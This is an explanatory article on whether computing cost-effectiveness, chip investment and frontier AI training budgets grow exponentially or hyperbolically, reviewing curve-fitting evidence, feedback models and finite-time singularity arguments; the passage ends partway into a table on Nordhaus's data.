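# Hyperbolic growth fits to chip investment and frontier AI training budgets

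## What is measured, and how the growth curves differ

Hyperbolic growth accelerates so strongly that its formula gives infinity at a finite date. Some forecasters think computing has improved hyperbolically, or at least faster than exponentially. They reason that cheaper chips attract more investment, which makes chips cheaper still. Others read the same history as exponential growth, meaning growth at a steady percentage rate.

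The disagreement matters little for describing the past, because both types of curve can fit the data closely, but it matters a lot for forecasting. A forecaster needs only the growth rate if it is steady, but also needs to know how it rises if it is rising. A small mistake about that rise can make the forecast wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand within a few decades.

Whether growth is fast, whether the growth rate is rising, and whether either can continue are separate questions. For example, a budget that quadruples every year for a decade grows very fast but at a constant rate, while an industry whose growth rises from 2 percent a year to 4 percent is accelerating but still growing slowly.

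### The quantities

Cost-effectiveness, or price-performance, is the computing performance that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, calculates it for AI chips by dividing the total performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Its figure rose from about 0.56 trillion bit-operations (operations weighted by the number of bits in each number) per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. An exponential fitted to the series grows 49 percent a year, doubling about every 1.7 years.

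That figure is an average over purchases. The best chip on the list, Google's TPU v6e, offered 3.6 trillion. Studies of the longer history often track the best machine instead. For example, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) kept only the data points that set a record in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. Records and averages can grow at different rates, so it matters which one a claim is based on.

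Semiconductor investment is what the chip industry spends on factories, equipment and research. It measures effort but doesn't by itself show how much performance that effort produced.

Training cost is the estimated cost of the final run that produces a finished AI model. It excludes earlier experiments and the later cost of serving users. Most studies look at "frontier" models, which are among the largest of their time. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), for example, has a main sample of 45 models that each ranked in the top ten by training computation at release.

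Company compute spending is a broader measure that covers everything a developer pays for computing, including experiments and serving users. It can rise because a product is popular, even if the models stay the same size. Epoch AI therefore separates computing for research and development from other computing when it breaks down a company's costs.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the computing and infrastructure bill of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the bill would be close to $40 billion a year, roughly ninety times the $433 million of 2023. These two figures can't show which kind of growth curve fits best, because every curve described below can pass through any two points.

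### Four curves

Let y be the quantity and t the time in years. The growth rate is the slope of ln y, the natural logarithm of y, against t. The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the growth rate, so a quantity growing at a continuous 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years. The curves differ in whether and how the doubling time changes.

Exponential growth has the formula ln y = a + bt. The rate is b forever and the doubling time never changes.

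Double-exponential growth has the formula ln y = c + e^(p + qt), with q above zero. The growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time shrinks by the same ratio every decade, for example by a fifth, but never reaches zero. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, proposed this form for computing.

Hyperbolic growth has the formula y = C / (T − t)^k, with k above zero. As t approaches the date T, called the finite-time singularity, the denominator goes to zero and y goes to infinity. The doubling time is 0.693 × (T − t) / k, which falls linearly to zero at T. Nagy and colleagues write the same curve as y = (1 + λ(a + bt))^(1/λ), a form that is convenient for statistics. A negative λ gives a hyperbola, and as λ goes to zero the formula becomes the plain exponential. A test for acceleration therefore checks whether λ is reliably below zero.

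Piecewise-exponential growth follows one exponential up to a break date and another after it, with no jump between them. If growth speeds up at the break, the doubling time drops once and then stays constant.

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and so on, for a total of four years. Hyperbolic growth is easy to confuse with double exponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks by a fixed ratio per decade of calendar time. As these doublings get shorter, less calendar time passes during each one, so each is only slightly shorter than the last. The total time therefore grows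 without limit, and there is no singularity.

Ord doubts that any researcher in the field takes the infinity literally. He treats it as physicists treat a singularity in a model, as a point where the model must break down. A hyperbola can still describe a stretch of history better than an exponential does, but it must stop fitting before the date at which it reaches infinity.

### A worked example

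Suppose a measure of computing was doubling every 3 years in 1980 and every 2 years in 2000. What should a forecaster in 2000 expect?

| Assumption about the doubling time | Doubling time in 2020 | Growth, 2000–2020 | Growth, 2000–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: stays at 2 years | 2 years | about 1,000-fold | about 185,000-fold |
| Piecewise: dropped once before 2000, now stays at 2 years | 2 years | about 1,000-fold | about 185,000-fold |
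| Double exponential: shrinks by a third every 20 years | 1 year 4 months | about 5,000-fold | about 47 million-fold |
| Hyperbolic: shrinks by 1 year every 20 years | 1 year | about 15,000-fold | about 3.3 trillion-fold |

In the twenty years to 2020, the exponential doubles 10 times, the double exponential 12.3 times and the hyperbola 13.9 times. The hyperbola's 3.9 extra doublings make its growth over the period about fifteen times the exponential's. The hyperbola reaches its singularity in 2040, when the double exponential is still finite, with a doubling time of nearly eleven months.

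Between 1980 and 2000, the years for which the forecaster has data, the two accelerating curves give similar growth, about 300-fold for the double exponential and about 275-fold for the hyperbola. Ordinary scatter in historical prices and speeds would hide this difference of less than a tenth. Nagy and colleagues had the same problem with real data, where their fitted curves lay close together over the period of observation and then diverged sharply.

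A forecaster could also ignore the change in pace and draw a single exponential through the whole period. Its doubling time would be about 2.5 years, and the forecast for 2020 would be growth of a little under 300-fold. Forecasts from the same two decades of history can therefore range from about 300-fold to 15,000-fold, depending on the curve.

### Why steepness is not acceleration

Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) describes exponential growth as "number keeps going up faster." This is true in absolute terms. A quantity that starts at 1 gains 1 in its first doubling and 1,024 in its eleventh. But the percentage gain is the same both times, and growth is faster than exponential only if the percentage rate rises.

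Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, but on a chart with a linear vertical axis it looks flat for a long time and then steep. The bend between the two parts doesn't mark a change in the growth rate, and its position depends on the range plotted. Adding ten more doublings to the chart makes the old steep part look flat, and a new bend appears further to the right.

A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 100 to 1,000. The slope of the line shows the growth rate, so exponential growth, which has a constant rate, is a straight line. Double-exponential and hyperbolic growth curve upward, slowing growth curves downward, and piecewise exponential growth has a corner where the rate changes.

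Loose use of the word "exponential" has caused confusion. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a survey by a research institute that works on AI risk, describes a dispute between Kurzweil and the researcher Ilkka Tuomi over whether computers had improved at a constant rate. Tuomi had criticized claims of exponential trends in computing. Kurzweil replied by comparing a computer used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second, with a recent $2,000 machine that ran a billion. The comparison shows that computers got vastly better, which Tuomi had not denied, but two machines are not enough to show whether the rate of improvement was constant.

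An upward bend on a logarithmic chart is better evidence, though people can read too much into it. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) treats such a bend as a possible sign that a singularity is approaching. A hyperbola does bend upward, but so does every other curve that outpaces an exponential, including some that grow much more slowly than a double exponential. Ord gives the example of growth at 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued, the growth rate would rise linearly, and the quantity would stay finite at every date.

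A single product cycle can also bend the curve in a short data series. In Epoch AI's data on AI chips, performance per dollar grew only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. This looks like dramatic acceleration on a logarithmic plot, but the data cover only twelve quarters, so one product cycle can account for most of the change. It would take data from several cycles to distinguish a steadily rising trend from a series of jumps.

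### Choosing between curves

A chart's appearance and closeness of fit are not enough to choose a growth curve. A piecewise exponential always fits at least as well as a plain exponential, because it becomes a plain exponential when its two slopes are equal. Any improvement in fit might reflect a real change in the growth rate, or only noise.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes that freedom. Its formula is k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L), where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, meaning how probable the observed data are if the curve and its assumed scatter are correct. Lower scores are better. With 45 data points, an additional parameter improves the score only if it makes the data at least about seven times as probable. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores on the same data. By a common convention,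 a difference under 2 is negligible and one above 10 is very strong evidence for the lower-scoring curve.

The score is reliable only if its assumptions about scatter are right. If several neighboring points sit above a line because of one lucky design or one odd data source, treating them as independent will make the cluster look like curvature. Nagy and colleagues accounted for this by allowing the deviations of nearby points to be correlated. They still warned that judging a fit on the data used to produce it is unreliable, even with a penalty for parameters.

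The second check is therefore to test a curve on data not used to fit it. In cross-validation, an analyst splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits the curve to nine, measures the error on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been held out once. Epoch AI used this alongside BIC in 2024 to compare exponential, piecewise and hyperbolic curves for the computation behind AI models. Cross-validation catches curves that fit noise. It is a weaker test of forecasting than it sounds, because when the parts are random, most of the held-out points have neighbors on both sides in time, and the curve only has to fill gaps.

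A harder test is to extrapolate without using any data from the later years. Epoch AI tried a version of this with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point). If training compute grew by a factor of four to five each year from there, it would reach between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

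The data behind the four-to-five-times rate included GPT-4 itself, so this close match is not an independent test. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2 times a year across notable models and 6.9 times at the frontier. Those rates give projections of about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the top is almost nine times the bottom after less than three years, and both projections assume exponential growth.

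## How cheaper chips and rising investment could speed each other up

An accelerating curve is easier to believe if some mechanism in the industry would make growth accelerate. The best-known proposed mechanism for computing is in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, which by itself makes computing improve exponentially. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it. Kurzweil concludes that this adds "a second level of exponential growth", making growth double-exponential.

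Cheaper computing plausibly attracts more money, although this depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. The claim that more money makes growth accelerate needs an extra assumption.

### What extra spending does to the growth rate

Suppose cost-effectiveness grows 40 percent a year and spending on computers grows 15 percent a year. The amount of computing people buy each year then grows 61 percent annually (1.40 × 1.15 = 1.61). It doubles about every year and a half, compared with every two years if spending stayed flat. But the growth rate stays at 61 percent, because multiplying two growing exponentials produces a faster exponential.

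Growth accelerates only if the extra spending raises the growth rate of chips' cost-effectiveness, for example to 45 percent the next year and 50 percent the year after.

In Kurzweil's equations, computing power per unit of cost, V, is proportional to W, the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to N × V, where N is spending on computation. Since V is proportional to W, the percentage growth rate of knowledge is proportional to N, so doubling spending doubles the percentage rate at which computers improve.

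This is a very strong assumption. In the example, spending doubles every five years, so cost-effectiveness would go from growing 40 percent a year to growing almost 100 percent a year after five years. After twenty years, a dollar would buy about 250 times as much computing each year as the year before. Kurzweil leaves out two things that could prevent this: twice as many engineers may make less than twice as much progress, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

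The 2001 essay also contains an algebra error. Its solution is an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises by the same amount each year. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil solved the equations correctly and got a double exponential, whose growth rate rises by the same percentage each year.

The bigger problem is that spending in these equations grows at a fixed rate even if computers stop improving, whereas in Kurzweil's verbal argument better computers attract more money. He gets a double exponential only because the equations omit this feedback. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, asked why the resources do not respond to progress, and pointed out that any such response would produce a finite-time singularity. If spending is proportional to W^m, where W is knowledge and m is above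 zero, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W^(1+m), which gives a hyperbola.

Kurzweil rejects hyperbolic growth because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a finite world. In the 2005 appendix, he instead proposes that knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to W log W, which gives a double exponential. He justifies this with a network effect, in which a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users. This may be true of the internet, but it has nothing to do with investment in chips. He also preferred the double exponential because it seemed to match a chart of twentieth-century computers.

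### From feedback to growth curves

A simple equation covers most of the possibilities. Let A be cost-effectiveness, and suppose it rises at the rate

dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a positive constant and r measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). If r is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. If r is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the rate rises with A, and the solution is a hyperbola.

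The singularity comes after 1 / ((r − 1) × g) years, where g is the initial growth rate expressed as a continuous rate. Growth of 40 percent a year is a continuous rate of 0.336, so r = 2 puts the singularity three years away, r = 1.1 puts it 30 years away, and r = 1.01 puts it nearly 300 years away. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec worked through the same family of equations and was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that any exponent above 1 is enough.

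When r is close to 1, ordinary scatter in the data again makes it too hard to tell which case applies. After ten years, for example, the curve with r = 1.01 has grown 30.6-fold and the exponential 28.9-fold.

This sharp divide between exponential and hyperbolic growth is partly a product of the formula. Ord replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A) and asks how long A takes to reach infinity. Climbing a small step dA takes dA / f(A) of time, so the total is

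T = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting value of A to infinity.

If this "blow-up" integral is finite, there is a singularity at T. If it is infinite, there is none, however fast A grows.

The integral can be treated as a sum of doubling times. With f(A) = A, every doubling takes equally long, so the sum is infinite. With f(A) = A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the sum is finite. With f(A) = A log A, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n as long as the first. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... is infinite, so A grows as a double exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time.

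| dA/dt is proportional to | How A grows | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | as t² | No |
| A | exponentially | No |
| A log A | as a double exponential | No |
| A (log A)² | as the exponential of 1/(T − t) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | as 1/(T − t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | as 1/(T − t) | Yes |

Ord thinks A log A could arise when the two factors have separate causes. For example, A might be the number of AI researchers, each contributing in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. But Ord calls this a narrow zone, since duplicated work or increasingly scarce ideas could easily push growth out of it.

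The integral runs to infinity, so measurements over a limited range of A cannot establish that a singularity lies ahead. Slow growth over that range could be offset by faster growth later, and fast growth by slower growth. A decade of rising growth rates is evidence of acceleration during that decade, but extending the curve further requires an assumption about f(A) beyond the measured range.

### The time needed to go round the loop

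Feedback acts instantly in a differential equation, but in the chip industry it takes time. A company has to sell its current chips, use the proceeds to develop the next generation, and build or refit factories before the cost of computing falls again. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. Over five rounds, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is roughly double exponential, but every value is finite. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², with time measured in rounds, A reaches infinity at the end of the first round. The delay between rounds alone removes the singularity, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

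A singularity requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Halving the length each time is enough, as with the doublings in Solomonoff's example. The rounds shorten too slowly if the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on, because the total time then grows without limit. If the rounds do shorten fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters as long as A keeps rising without bound, so even adding 1 to A each round would produce a singularity.

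Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent may revise its own software tools in seconds, but Ord expects a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips, to take decades. The hardware loop is therefore one of the least likely places for a singularity, even without counting the time needed to build a factory.

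Growth accelerates even with a fixed generation time if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the previous one. It can also accelerate for a while because rounds are getting shorter. If each round multiplies A by the same factor and the generation time eventually stops falling, growth settles into a new, faster exponential. A chart covering only the transition would look like the start of a hyperbola.

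### A small model of demand and investment

None of this shows how strong the feedback is for chips, which depends on buyers as well as engineers. The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers, of what would have to be true for cheaper chips and rising investment to produce acceleration. Let I be investment in chip technology, and suppose

growth rate of A = c × I^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra investment turns into faster progress. If λ is 1, doubling investment doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41 percent, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work.

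The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is 0.2, a doubling of cost-effectiveness cuts the growth rate by 13 percent unless investment rises. Kurzweil assumed that β is zero, which means progress never gets harder.

Next, assume the industry invests a fixed share of its revenue and passes all improvements on to buyers, so the price of a unit of computing is 1/A. The price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. The quantity sold is then proportional to A^ε, and revenue, which is quantity times price, is proportional to A^(ε−1).

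If the price elasticity of demand for computing, ε, is 1, buyers respond to a halved price by buying twice as much computing, and revenue doesn't change. If ε is below 1, cheaper chips reduce the industry's revenue and therefore its investment. Kurzweil's claim that better computing attracts more resources therefore holds only if ε is above 1 or the money comes from somewhere other than sales.

Substituting revenue for investment makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ(ε−1)−β). This is the equation dA/dt = kA^r again, with r = 1 + λ(ε − 1) − β. A 1 percent improvement in chips raises revenue by (ε − 1) percent, which speeds up progress by λ(ε − 1) percent, but it also makes further progress β percent harder. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ(ε − 1) exceeds β.

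The table starts each case at 40 percent growth a year, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.2, and varies only the elasticity.

| Elasticity ε | Revenue when the price halves | r | Growth rate after A has risen 100-fold | Years to rise 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls 13% | 0.7 | 9% a year | 30 |
| 1.0 | unchanged | 0.8 | 14% a year | 22 |
| 1.4 | rises 32% | 1.0 | 40% a year | 14 |
| 1.6 | rises 52% | 1.1 | 70% a year | 11 |
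| 2.0 | doubles | 1.3 | 282% a year | 7 |

With these values, growth accelerates only if the elasticity is above 1.4. Between 1 and 1.4, cheaper chips attract more investment, which speeds up progress compared with a flat budget. Growth still slows despite this positive feedback, because the extra money doesn't fully make up for the increasing difficulty.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a more general form of the same condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They describe a feedback loop as a chain of elasticities, each giving the percentage change in one quantity when the one before it changes by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. Growth sustains its own acceleration if the strengths of the loops running from A back to its rate of change add up to more than 1. Here, the direct effect of existing technology contributes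 1 − β and the route through revenue contributes λ(ε − 1).

Cunningham and colleagues also stress that elasticities can change. In one of their examples, two necessary processes have costs that add up, but only one gets cheaper. In a computer whose cost is split equally between processors and memory, cheaper processors alone could never cut the total by more than half, and later improvements would reduce it much less than early ones. Demand can also weaken, for instance when buyers have put cheap computing to its most valuable uses. In either case, growth may accelerate for a few years and then slow down.

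### What a steady history would imply

If cost-effectiveness improved at a constant rate for decades while investment kept rising, the model suggests that the feedback was not working and is unlikely to take off soon.

For the growth rate to stay constant, the boost from rising investment must exactly cancel the increasing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of investment equals β times the growth rate of A. With cost-effectiveness growing 40 percent a year and investment 15 percent, λ/β is about 2.4 and the dividing line is an elasticity of about 1.42. The elasticity would equal that value if falling prices generated all of the growth in investment.

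But some of the growth in investment probably had other causes, such as a growing economy or companies reinvesting a larger share of their revenue. If these causes account for 5 percent a year, the remaining growth implies an elasticity of only 1.27, and the loop is too weak to accelerate. In this model, steady improvement that requires ever larger budgets is evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors. A real rise in the growth rate of cost-effectiveness would be better evidence for the loop, though outside money could also cause such a rise.

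### When investment can take no larger share

Spending on chips can outgrow the economy only until it reaches the largest share of income that people are willing to spend on them. After that, chip spending grows at the same rate as the economy, and falling prices no longer raise revenue.

Suppose that chip revenue starts at 1 percent of the economy and can't exceed 10 percent, that the economy grows 3 percent a year, and that the elasticity is 2. Chips' cost-effectiveness grows 40 percent a year at first, then faster. The formula's singularity is just under ten years away, but revenue reaches its ceiling after a little more than five. By then, chips are 12 times as cost-effective as at the start and improving by 102 percent a year.

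Growth then slows, because chips keep getting harder to improve while investment rises by only 3 percent a year. Ten years after investment reaches its ceiling, the growth rate is down to 38 percent, slightly below where it started. In the long run it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of the economy, or 7.7 percent a year.

A company can postpone this by investing a larger fraction of its revenue. With λ at 0.5, doubling that fraction raises the growth rate by 41 percent, but only once. The data will show acceleration until the fraction stops rising. Borrowing has a similar effect.

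Kurzweil answered the general objection that exponential trends run out of resources by pointing to the growing power of the tools and the variety of the environment, including human ingenuity and changing markets. He did not list money, although the argument for a second exponential depends on it. The 2005 appendix puts the resources available for computation at about $1 trillion a year. At the 15 percent annual growth used in the earlier example, that would reach $66 trillion in thirty years, more than the world economy produced in 2005.

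If progress never got harder (β = 0), however, it would keep accelerating even after investment reached the ceiling and could grow only as fast as the economy. The growth rate of cost-effectiveness would rise by a constant percentage each year, producing a double exponential. With λ at 1, this is Kurzweil's own model. The acceleration would be modest, because the growth rate would rise by only about 3 percent a year, for example from 40 percent to a little over 41.

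The stronger objection to the ceiling is that the economy might not keep growing at 3 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, analyze an economy in which AI can replace human workers. Companies can then build workers as well as machines, so reinvested output expands every input to production. Let b be the percentage by which output rises when the combined stock of machines and AI workers grows by 1 percent. In the notation used here, growth is hyperbolic if λ/β + b exceeds 1. Using a published estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculate that b need only exceed about 0.68, while standard arguments put it near 1. In such an economy, chip investment would grow rapidly even as a constant share of output. The result depends on AI substituting well for human labor across the economy, so it can't explain acceleration in the decades before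 such AI existed.

### Feedback through AI itself

AI developers have a revenue loop of their own. A more capable model earns more revenue, which buys more computing to train a better model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual firms. On its own, the loop accelerates if a 1 percent rise in training compute raises revenue by more than 1 percent. That percentage response is the product of two elasticities, that of revenue with respect to capability and that of capability with respect to training compute. If it were 0.8, revenue would keep growing but would not by itself make training compute grow faster than exponentially.

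Cheaper computing can also speed up its own improvement through research labor, without any rise in spending. Sandberg describes a model by Solomonoff in which yearly spending on AI stays constant. Each dollar buys more AI researchers as computing gets cheaper, and more researchers make computing improve faster. If a year's spending initially adds as many AI researchers as there are computer scientists, the model reaches a singularity in under five years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes between 21 and 22 years. The wait grows by far less than a factor of a hundred because most of the growth comes from AI researchers improving the computers they run on. Solomonoff's model, like Kurzweil's, has no term for progress getting harder.

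Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if algorithms have historically improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns to research are high enough for an explosion once AI can do all the research. In the notation above, this usual test for such loops is that λ/β exceeds 1. For the chip loop, λ/β times (ε − 1) must exceed 1 instead, because investors respond to sales. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but chips that are twice as cost-effective don't automatically double the industry's revenue.

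Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the research loop is now. They calculate that the loop would sustain acceleration if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent per point since coding agents launched, and rising. They leave the economic loops out of the calculation, partly because those loops are slower.

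Feedback loops that are each too weak to produce explosive growth may produce it together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with feedback from higher output to research budgets. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This result describes a future in which AI does the research, so it gives little reason to expect hyperbolic growth in the earlier record of chip prices, when people did nearly all the research.

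### Why an impossible endpoint does not rule out a hyperbola

Sandberg describes economists who, like Kurzweil, reject hyperbolic growth because it ends in infinity. They require a plausible model of knowledge to hold for all time. This rules out r above 1, which makes knowledge infinite at some future date, and r below 1, which implies that knowledge started from zero at some past date. Only r = 1 remains, so they conclude that knowledge must grow exponentially.

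Sandberg and Ord both answer that a simplified model doesn't have to hold forever. Exponential growth happens even though it can't continue forever in a finite world either. Ord adds that a hyperbola might fit only briefly and still cover a very large range of A, because A rises by many orders of magnitude in the curve's last few years.

The capped chip model shows that extending a hyperbola can give good forecasts for a few years and poor ones later. The model follows a hyperbola exactly for its first five years. A forecaster who extended that curve from year 3 to year 5 would correctly predict that cost-effectiveness will reach 10.4 times its starting level, while one who assumed exponential growth at the year-3 rate would predict only 8.7 times. For year 9, the hyperbola gives about 2,900 times the starting level and the exponential gives 60. The model reaches 106, because spending hit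 its ceiling after year 5. A forecaster could have foreseen that ceiling from data on chip revenue as a share of the economy, but not from the first three years of data on cost-effectiveness.

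## Fits to a century of data on the cost of computing

The best-known statistical evidence that computing improves faster than exponentially comes from Nagy and colleagues. They ruled out a single exponential in all six of the long data series they tested, but could not tell whether a hyperbola, a double exponential or two exponentials joined at a break should replace it. The second result matters more for forecasting, because the joined exponentials imply growth at a constant rate from here on, while the other two curves imply ever faster growth.

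### Six series of records

The data come from Koh and Magee's 2006 database on three functions of information technology: storing, transmitting and calculating with information. Each function has one series for raw performance and one for performance per dollar, in 2004 dollars, so only three of the six series concern cost-effectiveness. The calculation series, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The storage series start with punch cards. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century.

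Koh and Magee fitted an exponential to each series and treated each point's deviation from the curve as independent of the others. Nagy and colleagues checked the deviations and found that the growth rate was not constant and the deviations were not independent. They replaced the exponential with their power function, which is a hyperbola when its shape parameter λ is negative.

The regression also allows for correlated deviations from the trend, with a correlation of e^(−d/ρ) between points d years apart, and estimates ρ along with the trend. If ρ is five years, the deviations of machines built five years apart have a correlation of 0.37, and those of machines built fifteen years apart have a correlation of only 0.05.

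The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. In this model the doubling time changes by 0.693 × λ years every year, so a λ of −0.05 would shorten it by about four months each decade.

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares the long data series. In a version of the MIPS-per-dollar series that MIRI extended to 2014, performance per dollar rose about 250-fold in the 48 years before the 1940s, a doubling time of six years. The doubling time averaged 1.6 years from 1940 to 2014 and 1.2 years from 2000 to 2014.

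Every negative λ implies a singularity date, but Nagy and colleagues found the uncertainties much too large for those dates to be meaningful. As an invented example, suppose the doubling time is now 1.5 years and λ lies between −0.02 and −0.08. The whole range is below zero, which rules out exponential growth, but the singularity is 108 years away if λ is −0.02 and 27 years away if it is −0.08.

### Why the data don't pick a winner

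Nagy and colleagues then fitted the other two accelerating curves and compared all four models by their BIC scores, which penalize extra parameters. The exponential has four parameters, the hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the joined exponentials have six, including two for the scatter in each case.

Despite the heaviest penalty, the joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in all of the six series except bandwidth. The hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four of the six. None of these margins was large enough to rank the curves with confidence. The joined exponentials did beat the single exponential by a statistically significant margin in all six series, which confirms the rejection of the single exponential by a second method.

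"Superexponential" here means only that growth was faster late in the record than early on, and a single speed-up decades ago would be enough to produce that.

Nagy and colleagues expected the best-scoring curve, two joined exponentials, to forecast poorly. If an analyst allows two trends, nothing rules out a third, and the curve doesn't show when a third might start. This is a fair criticism of the joined exponentials as a theory, but it doesn't make the smooth curves any more likely to be true.

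Three of the four researchers drew a bolder conclusion in *The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011), arguing that finite-time singularities in technology are plausible and deserve to be taken seriously. In support, they wrote that the hyperbola fit better than the double exponential "more often than not", but they left out the joined exponentials, which had scored better still.

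Like Ord, they take the singularity to mean that the trend must break before that date, so their claim is milder than it sounds. Their example is a hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, with a singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Falling birth rates broke that trend long before the date.

An appendix to the main paper derives the power function from assumptions about innovation. It assumes that each record-breaking machine needs many components and appears when the last of them is ready. Its arrival time is therefore the maximum of many random times, and such maxima tend toward a known family of probability distributions. If the cost of a machine is the negative logarithm of the probability that the innovation has arrived by a given time, performance per dollar follows the power function. But the family includes distributions for every sign of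 λ, so the same derivation permits slower-than-exponential, exponential and hyperbolic growth. Nagy and colleagues took the sign from the data. The theory explains why this formula might be sensible to fit, but it gives no independent reason to expect acceleration.

### What records and changing technologies do to the trend

Nagy and colleagues followed Koh and Magee in using only record-setting machines. This restriction has side effects, but it is practical because an incomplete database can still give a well-defined series if it includes the best machines.

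Uneven coverage can distort a series of record-setting machines. Suppose the database has one machine for a typical early year and thirty for a typical later one. The best of thirty will usually be about two standard deviations above the average, so the record rises partly because the later years include more machines. Such a series also underrepresents stalls. If no machine beats the record for six years, the series has a gap where a series of averages would have six years of flat data. If the stall comes at the end of the period, it doesn't appear in the series.

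These effects could make growth seem to accelerate more than it did, though record-setting hardware doesn't always improve faster than the rest of the market. Epoch AI analyzed 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that trains most AI models) released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all of them, but only every 2.95 years among the best chips of each month.

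The choice to span several technologies probably matters more. A single technology tends to improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A record series switches technologies as soon as a better one overtakes the current one, so it excludes the old technology's decline. This is the right series for a buyer, because buyers switch too. But its growth rate depends on how often a better technology appears, which happens only a handful of times in a century.

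*What Next?*, a paper on research goals for information technology, divides the same history into three separate growth curves. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, then every 2.3 years with discrete electronics between 1955 and 1985, after which a third curve began. A single smooth, accelerating curve would fit all three quite well, but extrapolating from it would mean assuming that a still steeper segment will follow on schedule.

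Progress in computer storage had slowed by the time of MIRI's 2014 survey. Memory chips had gone from quadrupling in capacity every three years to doubling only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard drives had become exponentially cheaper for about thirty years until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. Prices rose and then stayed comparatively flat.

### Nordhaus's break in 1944

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) interpreted the data as showing a break in the trend. He collected 253 devices, from manual arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006, and used every machine with usable data instead of only the record-setting ones. He measured how fast each could carry out standard tasks, at first addition and later a suite of programs, and how much that speed cost. The best-fitting date for the break was 1944, although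 neighboring years fitted almost as well.

He also estimated a separate rate of decline in cost for each decade after 1945. The rates below are continuous, and the halving times follow from them.

| Period | Decline in the cost of computing | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
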